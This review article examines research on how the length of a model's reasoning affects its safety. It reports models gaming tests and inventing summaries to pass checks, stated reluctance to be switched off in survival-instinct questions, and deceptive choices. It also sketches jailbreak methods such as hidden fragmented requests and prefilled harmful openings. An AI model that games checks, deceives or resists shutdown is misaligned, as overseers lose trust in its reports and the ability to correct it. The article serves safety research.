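The researchers also read the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b, with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text. At low effort, the model assembled the request without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases. This fell to 21.7% at medium effort and 13.0% at high. The share of cases in which it gave a warning but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% at low effort to 10.0% at high. Fu and colleagues suggest that assembling the request and judging it may compete for the same limited reasoning, but they note that reading the reasoning can't prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

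Failure to assemble the hidden request can't explain why the unsafe-response rate fell with more effort. A model that fails to assemble the request can't fulfil it and so looks safe, but more effort should make that failure less common, which would raise the rate. Models could also usually solve the puzzle when the hidden request was harmless, and GPT-oss-20b did so in at least 95% of cases.

This probably explains much of the difference from Wu and Xiang's results, where refusal rates stayed flat. SORRY-Bench states its harmful requests openly, so there is little for further reasoning to uncover. When Fu and colleagues hid a request in one piece within the long text, GPT-oss-120b avoided fulfilling it 98% of the time at its ordinary setting. The method of changing the reasoning may also matter, since an effort level lets a model plan how long to reason, while budget forcing interrupts its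 reasoning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test one model with both methods on both kinds of request.

### Fewer harmful answers, but more detailed ones

All these rates treat a vague harmful answer and a precise one as equally bad. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning makes a harmful answer less likely but more detailed. They define the harm of a text T as

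H(T) = Σ_k f(P_k) h(P_k)

where P_k is a topic in the text, f is how dangerous that topic is and h is how much detail the text gives about it. The expected harm from an attack then depends on both the chance of a harmful answer and the harm that such an answer does. Suppose reasoning halves the chance from 20% to 10% but makes the answer three times as harmful. Expected harm rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although a safety test would record a large improvement.

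The evidence for the first half of the argument is fairly consistent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, responded to fewer jailbreaks than GPT-4o under three published attack methods (59.2% compared with 69.4%, 18.2% with 26.4%, and 5.7% with 12.2%). DeepSeek-R1 also responded less often than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. QwQ was an exception with one method. It responded 68.2% of the time, compared with 7.8% for a Qwen model of the same size.

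For the second half, judges compared pairs of answers and chose the more harmful and specific one. Human judges preferred o1-preview's answers by a ratio of 1.73 to 1, or about 63% of the time if we split the draws evenly. For QwQ, the human ratio was only 1.06, and one of the three model judges favoured the Qwen model's answers instead. The increase in detail is therefore clearest for o1-preview, but o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in more than the amount of reasoning.

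A better comparison would use the same model with and without reasoning. Lu and colleagues tried this by adding an instruction to reason step by step, and the models then responded to fewer jailbreaks. They also compared how harmful the answers were, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. According to the text, ratios above 1 mean that reasoning increased harm, but according to the caption, they mean that answers without reasoning were more harmful.

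The theory doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that each round of reasoning can only lead a model to reclassify acceptable content as dangerous, and that detail never decreases. The results from *SafeChain* cast doubt on the first assumption, at least for the R1 models. It is still useful to distinguish how likely a model is to give an unsafe answer from how detailed that answer is, because the rate of unsafe answers could stay flat while the answers themselves become more dangerous as the budget grows.

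### Systems that choose how much to reason

Li and Harris used StrongREJECT to test two systems that adjust the amount of reasoning automatically. ARM gave unsafe answers 89.8% of the time, compared with 38.7% for its comparison model. Plan-and-Budget did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for its comparison model.

ARM is a model that chooses between a direct answer, a short explanation, code and long reasoning. To train it, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ARM*, first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 10,800 questions, mostly mathematical, with a solution in each of the four formats. They then used reinforcement learning on 19,800 commonsense and mathematics questions, rewarding correct answers with a temporary bonus for formats that the model rarely used. None of the listed training data concerns safety, so this training did not teach ARM to reason longer about a dangerous request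 or to refuse it.

ARM's further training gave it different weights from its reference model, so the rise from 38.7% to 89.8% combines the effect of choosing a reasoning length with the effect of that training. The reference model, Qwen2.5-Base-3B, had no instruction tuning, so some of its apparently safe responses may have been failures to answer the question, whereas ARM's training taught it to answer questions. ARM refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than the base model, which fits this explanation. ARM may even reason more than the base model, since long reasoning is one of the formats it learned. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether shortening a model's reasoning makes it less safe.

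Plan-and-Budget may be better evidence because its reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been trained to follow instructions and rarely gave unsafe answers to these requests. If Plan-and-Budget only steers the reasoning and leaves the weights unchanged, retraining can't explain the rise in unsafe answers. But any instructions it adds to the prompt could also affect refusals, and Li and Harris give too little detail to separate that effect from the effect of changing the reasoning length.

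ARM allows a cleaner test because a user can override its automatic choice with a special token that selects one of the four formats. Having ARM answer the same harmful requests in each format would vary the reasoning while keeping the weights fixed. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen models on the same questions without the bonus for rare formats. Testing those models on StrongREJECT would show how much of the rise comes from the training alone.

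## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning budget can change whether a model refuses only if the reasoning affects that decision. In open models, researchers can usually predict a refusal before the reasoning begins, and the outcome rarely changes after its first fifth. But in close cases, the wording of the opening sentence can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

### What each account predicts

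The outcome could become settled at three different times, and each implies a different effect of the budget.

| When the outcome is settled | Reasoning cut short | Reasoning forced longer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | No change | No change |
| During the reasoning | A change, if the cut comes before that point | Little change |
| At the switch from reasoning to answer | No change, or more refusals | No change, or fewer refusals |

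The last row has two versions. If the switch itself weakens refusal, the length of the reasoning shouldn't matter, because every budget ends with the same switch. If the model loses its refusal because of something it wrote while reasoning, shorter reasoning should lead to more refusals.

Wu and Xiang found that refusal rates stayed flat between 100 and 16,000 tokens. This result fits all three accounts, provided that any decision during the reasoning comes within the first 100 tokens. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need experiments on what happens within the reasoning.

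### Predicting refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which resemble harmful requests. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the outcome of the vote from the last layer's vector for the first reasoning token.

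The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the first token's text did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

An outcome can be predictable without being fixed before the reasoning starts. Suppose a model reasons about every request and refuses nearly all requests about weapons and almost none about cooking. A probe that detected only the topic would predict refusals well, even though the reasoning produced them. The probe also makes mistakes, and some of these may be cases where the reasoning could go either way.

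Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found a similar signal a little later in the reasoning. After 20 sentences, a probe of the model's internal state could predict fairly well whether an answer given up to 50 sentences later would be safe. It did better than people and language models that read the written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to the outcome. In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then answered it.

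### Resampling from partial reasoning

A stronger test is to stop the reasoning partway and see how often the model refuses from there. Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is the average of

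4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If each answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips usually don't split evenly. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. An average of 0.2 could mean that about one answer in 20 goes against the majority at every cut, or that most cuts always give the same outcome and a few are close to coin flips.

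The researchers call the samples behind this measure both "final responses" and "continuations", so it is unclear whether the model resumed its reasoning after the cut or answered at once. If it answered at once, the low value shows that the model would answer consistently at that point, but not that further reasoning would leave the answer unchanged. Comparing the refusal rate of the same trace at 20% and at 100% would show whether the answer changes.

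The researchers also compared the models with and without reasoning, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where it changed, three of the models mostly became more willing to comply with both harmless and harmful requests, while GPT-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both. No model improved on both kinds of request, so reasoning mostly changed how cautious the models were without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

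### What the 74% figure means

When a model reasons about a harmful request, it often seems to switch between refusing and helping. Ri and colleagues report that about 74% of these apparent switches happen when the outcome is already settled.

To measure this, the researchers took four reasoning traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers cut each of these traces just before and just after every swing and sampled 100 answers from each cut. They counted the outcome as settled before the swing if at least 95 of the 100 answers from the earlier cut were of the same kind.

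The 74% is therefore a share of swings, and most traces contain no swing. It doesn't mean that 74% of reasoning is for show or that 74% of requests have a fixed outcome. About a quarter of the swings happened while the outcome was still undecided.

Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers. The share with no effect at all is probably lower, because with 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% wouldn't be significant. Some of the swings may also be labelling errors, since the three labelling models agreed fully on only 64.4% of the text segments in a check. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

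### Different reasoning for the same prompt

If a model decided whether to refuse before it began reasoning, its decision wouldn't depend on which reasoning trace it produced. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this by generating five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows how much the scores varied across all 25 answers to a prompt and among the five answers that shared a trace.

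| Model | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning influences refusal. The averages for the first three models are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the average standard deviation within traces would be lower than the one across all answers even if the trace had no influence. Suppose a prompt has 25 answers, five from each of five traces, and 24 are refusals while one complies by chance. The standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within traces, because four of the traces show no variation. This effect can't explain the fifteenfold drop for GPT-oss-20b.

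Results for individual prompts are more convincing. When asked how to commit identity theft, R1-Llama-8B complied fully in every answer from two of its reasoning traces and refused in every answer from the other three. But as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, reaching the same decision in every trace wouldn't show that a model had decided beforehand, because it might decide during its reasoning and reach the same decision each time.

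To find where the traces diverge, the researchers took 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. The outcome was often settled after a single sentence in R1-Llama-8B, but more gradually in GPT-oss-20b.

Small differences in that first sentence could change whether the model refused. If R1-Llama-8B's reasoning about identity theft began by saying that someone was asking how to do it, the model refused in all 15 attempts. If it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The two openings had similar effects on R1-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the same larger model.

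These results are compatible with the probe's success, because most prompts have a predictable outcome and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose the exceptions. Even on those, R1-Llama-8B usually settled the outcome well within the first 20% of its reasoning, the earliest cut that Ri and colleagues tested. Because of this selection, the 32 prompts can't show how common such cases are.

### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

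Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, locate the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of the prompt and reasoning. In models with weak safety, such as R1-Llama-8B, the probe's refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

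The probe may be detecting a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because its two sets of training examples differ in topic as well as in outcome. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical model, signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the request in 11 of the 14 cases that it went on to refuse. The model showed the same signs in the six cases where it complied, but no refusal formed. Li and Harris found a similar gap between recognition and refusal across a model's layers.

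Yin and colleagues also identified attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. When they switched off 3% of the heads, attack success fell below 10%. This shows that those heads affect the answer, although the tests didn't check whether the model also began refusing harmless requests.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal in R1 models drops at the start of the output instead. They compared R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using internal directions associated with refusal. The signal looked fairly similar in both while they processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it fell sharply in the R1 models but stayed strong in the chat models.

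When the researchers forced R1-Llama-8B to begin its reasoning with the word "Safety", its unsafe-response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. This doesn't prove that the drop in the signal causes unsafe answers, because the word itself could prompt the model to discuss safety, whatever its earlier state. Such openings can also make a model more cautious in general. A longer one, "Let's think about safety first", raised false refusals on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%. When Ri and colleagues tried the same sentence on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

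Both drops could be real if the signal is weak when the reasoning starts, recovers as the model considers the request, and falls again before the answer. This would also fit another result from Ri and colleagues, who found that internal vectors separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance well at the start and end of the reasoning but poorly in the middle. If the signal is strong midway for nearly all harmful requests, it can't be used to predict which ones the model will refuse.

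The resampling results don't rule out the late drop as firmly as they seem to. A model has to close its reasoning before it answers, even when that reasoning is cut short, so every sampled answer comes after the switch from reasoning to answering. If that switch always weakened refusal in the same way, the outcome would look settled from the earliest cut, even though the switch caused it.

### Comparing the predictions with measured budgets

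Ri and colleagues also tested their models with shortened and lengthened reasoning. In most of them, longer reasoning, up to its natural length, tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-oss-20b was again an exception, and its compliance tended to fall. Blocking the end marker to force still more reasoning changed little in any model.

These results count against the idea that the outcome is always fixed before the reasoning starts, since the amount of reasoning would then make no difference. They are consistent with the model deciding during the reasoning, usually early. An early decision would also help reconcile Jiang and colleagues' results with Wu and Xiang's. However, Jiang and colleagues removed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, which also changes the text the model sees before it answers, so length isn't the only thing that changed.

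When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the late drop shrank and refusals became more common. This favours the version of their account in which the reasoning itself contributes to the drop. But we would expect the same result if the reasoning gradually shifted the model's decision towards complying, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the effect of length alone.

Training may determine whether more reasoning makes a model refuse more or less. OpenAI trained GPT-oss-20b to reason about safety policies before answering, whereas the R1 models learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, with no documented safety training of their own. That could explain why GPT-oss-20b decides more gradually whether to refuse, and why it refuses more when it reasons. But the models also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

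A probe on the first token would probably do worse on requests whose harm becomes clear only during the reasoning, such as Fu and colleagues' scattered fragments. None of these studies tested that.

### Safety in the first few answer tokens

Before reasoning models became common, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* showed that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the original pretrained models. They gave both models in each pair the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

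Even the pretrained models looked safe when their answers began with a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

The researchers blame the training data, which rarely includes examples of an assistant starting to give dangerous help and then stopping. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these examples either, because a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

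An R1 model writes its reasoning before its answer. Yang and colleagues found that this reasoning usually began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. By the time the model starts its answer, it may have written hundreds of tokens about how to fulfil the request. If its safety training covered only direct answers, it has had little training in refusing at that point.

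Later research suggests that a model's recognition of harm lasts longer than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful answers. At those tokens, the model's internal state clearly reflected the harm, and did so more strongly further into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and write an explicit decision before it answers. This training has an effect throughout the assessment, and the effect peaks near the decision. An inference budget that cut the assessment short could therefore remove the tokens that make the model safer.

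Safety training can be shallow in the sense that it affects only the first few tokens of an answer. But every token passes through the model's layers, and the model still needs many layers to produce those first tokens correctly. Skipping layers can therefore damage a refusal from its first word, and a longer reasoning budget doesn't restore the skipped layers.

### Safety classifiers that reason in one sentence

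Many providers also use a separate classifier to check requests and answers for harm. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B for this task with different amounts of reasoning. Full explanations averaged about 300 tokens and one-sentence explanations about 15. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

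| Training | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One sentence | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full length | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, a one-sentence explanation worked as well as a full one. The model trained in both modes did as well with its reasoning switched off, so the benefit of learning from explanations doesn't seem to depend on the model writing them out later. Longer reasoning helped more with custom policies, which can contradict the rules the classifier learned in training. As with planted instructions, reasoning seems most useful when a model has to apply a rule it has just read.

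*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared classifiers trained on the same data with and without reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B as the base, the classifier scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it on a 100-point F1 scale. Sampling the reasoning again changed the majority verdict for only about 5% of inputs. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a classifier that writes no intermediate reasoning. In six of nine tests, it was better than the reasoning model it learned from at finding the words that made a prompt unsafe.

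These classifiers learned to work with little or no reasoning, so their results don't predict what happens when a budget cuts short the reasoning of a model that learned to reason at length. They also only label harm, while a chat model has to act on the harm it recognises. The R1 models seem to fail largely at acting on it.

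## Misaligned behaviour other than harmful answers as reasoning lengthens

Longer reasoning can also affect whether a model deceives its user, cheats on a task or objects to being switched off, but these behaviours don't all change in the same direction. In the most direct comparisons, models gamed tests somewhat more often at high effort than at low effort, but recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first.

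Results like these could mean that reasoning changes a model's aims, or that the aims stay the same and the model gets better at acting on them or putting them into words. For example, a model may cheat on a programming test more often at high effort simply because it can now write cheating code that passes. Few experiments distinguish between these explanations.

### Chosen and imposed length

Models reason for longer on harder problems, where they also make more mistakes. Failures would therefore become more common as reasoning lengthens even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

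Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied reasoning length in two setups. In the controlled setup, the prompt gave most models a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and a keyword ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", while OpenAI's models ran at their built-in effort levels. In the natural setup, the prompt mentioned no budget, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. This compares answers to the same question, but it can't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more after it has already gone wrong.

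Imposed budgets have a different weakness, which is that they may not change how much the model reasons. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller, so the researchers treated the two as the same setting. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) likewise found that effort levels barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic. Finding no difference in behaviour between effort levels therefore means little unless the researchers also measured how much the model reasoned.

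### Tasks that get worse

Gema and colleagues looked for *inverse scaling*, where performance falls as the model reasons more. They found none on ordinary school arithmetic, so they designed tasks to provoke it.

In the simplest task, the model had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with long reasoning when the distractors were mathematical. In one case, the prompt described a board game and a video game and mentioned a 13% chance that they were imported. With a large reasoning budget, the model considered the answer 2 several times, then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

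Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours, which predict grades best, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students largely fixed this.

On logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts when they chose how long to reason. When the researchers imposed the length, accuracy rose with length in four models and showed no clear trend in the other five. Long reasoning on these puzzles therefore seems to be mostly a sign that the model is struggling.

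These errors show that a model can reach a sound answer and then abandon it after further reasoning, though none of them involves a bad aim. The same could happen to a sound judgement about safety.

### Stated willingness to be switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the nine models 15 sets of questions on subjects such as power-seeking and accepting new training objectives. One set, Survival Instinct, is about being switched off. In a typical question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug this one, and the model has to answer whether it is okay with that.

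Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer that expressed no survival preference 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with the most. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed at 71–72%.

The researchers picked this set for closer analysis because its trends were clear, but they describe the trends across all 15 sets as mostly weak or noisy. They classified more than four fifths of the 135 combinations of model and question set as showing no clear rise or fall. Sonnet 4's result is therefore a finding about one model on one set of questions.

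With no reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any such preference. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged one but focused on whether it was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it again acknowledged one and used more emotional language. This looks more like a model elaborating on a preference than acquiring one. The model also often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. But its choice between the two answers also shifted, so more than its style changed.

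The keywords changed along with the reasoning budget, and telling a model to "ultrathink" about its own shutdown might itself prompt introspection. The questions are also hypothetical, and a model that says it would rather keep running may do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found less change in a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which was tested at every effort level on questions that forced it to choose between values. Higher effort made the model reason more often but didn't change how concentrated its choices were. The paper's caveat is that effort changed whether the model reasoned, not how deeply it reasoned once it started.

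### Consistent and erratic failures

A model that pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one that merely loses its way should fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

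Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour. Variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

If a model fails a pass/fail test a fraction e of the time, then bias² is e², variance is e(1 − e), and the two add up to e. In a hypothetical example, two models each face ten such tests. Model A always fails two of them and never fails the other eight, while Model B fails each test 20% of the time.

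| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

The failure rates are equal, but Model A's failures are entirely predictable and Model B's are mostly not. (Hägele and colleagues used this version for programming tasks, and one based on KL divergence for most of their multiple-choice results.)

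The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and some of the same safety questions. When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned, incoherence rose with length throughout. This could be because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more incoherence, so they also split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer half was substantially more incoherent.

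Imposing longer reasoning through a larger budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing incoherence on the science questions in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes. The contrast suggests that long reasoning is often a symptom of confusion, and that raising the budget wouldn't make most of these models more erratic.

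Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But incoherence is the share of error that is inconsistent, so it can rise even while consistent errors become more common. In their results, both kinds of error increased on questions with longer reasoning, and inconsistent errors increased faster.

Scattered failures don't rule out a bad goal either. If Model B sabotaged one run in five on purpose, its error-incoherence would still be 80%. The measure describes how predictable the outcomes are, so researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or actions, to infer a goal.

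When Hägele and colleagues repeated one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run, though they chose this example because it was among the most variable. If many of the Survival Instinct questions are also close to a coin flip for Sonnet 4, a small effect from longer reasoning could shift its stated wish to survive by 13 points without any settled change in what it prefers.

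The main experiments used tasks with a clear right answer, where the researchers don't think training rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

### Gaming tests

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the best comparison of this behaviour at low and high effort in the same models. It tests them in eight settings. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program checks only the length of the text. The model games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, the model plays a sales agent who can reach a quota only by recording invalid sales.

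Two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens, while OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro ran at low and high effort. On average, all six models gamed the tasks more often at the higher setting, and the effect was largest in OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the models. If the setting made no difference, all six rates would rise by chance about once in 64 tries, so the overall increase is probably real, though the effect on each model is uncertain.

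The results behind the average vary considerably by model and setting. Every model gamed at least one setting less often at higher effort. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with either reasoning budget, so turning reasoning off to avoid gaming could increase it.

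Greater ability could explain part of the increase. Two of the settings use programming problems with one incorrect test, and the model cheats by submitting code that passes every test, including the incorrect one. It usually has to solve the problem first, and more reasoning makes that easier. Inventing a summary or picking an answer that the prompt says will score well takes little skill, so a rise in those settings would be better evidence that reasoning changes the model's tendency to cheat.

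Some gaming may also reflect a misreading of what the user wants. Telling the models not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely did it anyway. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a stronger effect of wording in *ImpossibleBench*, where a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of programming tasks with contradictory tests. They ran each reasoning model at a single effort level or budget, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing it. But when they let models resubmit after a failure, average cheating on another set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

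Extra compute can also go to more attempts instead of longer reasoning, and this may matter more for agents that work for hours. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that as coding agents take more steps, the gap widens between their score on the test they can see and their real performance. The agents make most of their real improvement in the early steps, and later they increasingly find ways to raise only the visible score.

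Training seems to have a clearer effect on gaming than reasoning effort does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained versions gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits with that training's heavy use of programming problems. A higher budget may therefore partly give the model more opportunity to use habits it has already learned.

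### Honesty and deception

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, tested whether reasoning changes how often a model recommends deception. In a typical dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The researchers measured the probability that the model would choose the honest option and the probability that it would choose the deceptive one, both with no reasoning and after telling it to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

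Without reasoning, the open models tested, which had 4 to 30 billion parameters, favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised the probability of an honest choice, and longer reasoning generally raised it further. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the level of reasoning (low, medium or high) made almost no difference.

Some of the improvement in honesty doesn't come from the reasoning itself. Asking a model to reason could move it towards honesty before it wrote anything. The models also tended to pick whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this bias. Honesty improved more when the deceptive option came last.

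Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so reasoning tends to move the model away from them. When they sampled again, reworded the dilemma or added noise to the model's internal vectors, deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones. The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because resampling is more likely to change any less common answer, deceptive or not. If a model answers a dilemma honestly 80% of the time, a new sample will differ from a deceptive answer 80% of the time and from an honest one only 20% of the time.

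They also argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect. They had another model predict the recommendation from the reasoning, with any announcement of the decision removed. It correctly identified about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones. The 53% is far better than chance, although the researchers describe it as no better, because the model wrongly predicted deception in only about 3% of the honest cases. About half of the deceptive recommendations were evidently predictable from the reasoning.

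These dilemmas measure the advice a model gives, which may differ from what it would do if it had something to gain. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested actions instead, in a game where GPT-5-mini played an imposter who has to eliminate other players without being caught. High reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. In its high-effort plans, the model kept postponing attacks until there were no witnesses, and this caution gave the other players time to finish their missions. The game assigned the model a deceptive goal, so the result concerns how it pursued that goal.

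There is less evidence on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users wouldn't accept. *SchemeArena* (2026) compares scheming across models and situations, and tests whether scheming in an agent's reasoning leads to scheming in its actions, but it doesn't compare effort levels. Outside the AI companies' own reports, no one appears to have published a controlled comparison of scheming at low and high effort in the same model.

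### Reasoning patterns that increase compliance

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length, and the best evidence comes from tests with harmful requests. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, first compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. GPT-4.1 scored each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 3 or more counted as harmful.

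| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Mathematics, thinking off | Mathematics, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% | 41.67% | 42.11% |

The researchers call this *reasoning-induced misalignment* and describe it as a trade-off between reasoning and safety. The last model doesn't fit that description well, because thinking nearly doubled its rate of harmful answers but hardly changed its mathematics score. Greater ability is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in its harmful answers.

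They then looked for habits in the reasoning that went with harmful answers. Some models looked for confirmation of their first idea without checking it, some relied on familiar shortcuts, and some followed only part of the instructions. The researchers call these *effort-minimising patterns*. When they started the reasoning with a sentence committing the model to one of these habits, harmful answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models. However, the comparison group had instructions to avoid the same habits, so that group's unusual caution may explain part of the gap.

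A training experiment separates the effect of the patterns from the effect of length more clearly. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on school mathematics problems with long written solutions. One version of the solutions contained the effort-minimising patterns, and another of similar length had them removed. Neither version contained anything harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 15 points on average with the first version and about 2 with the second, and the first version caused the larger increase in seven of the eight models.

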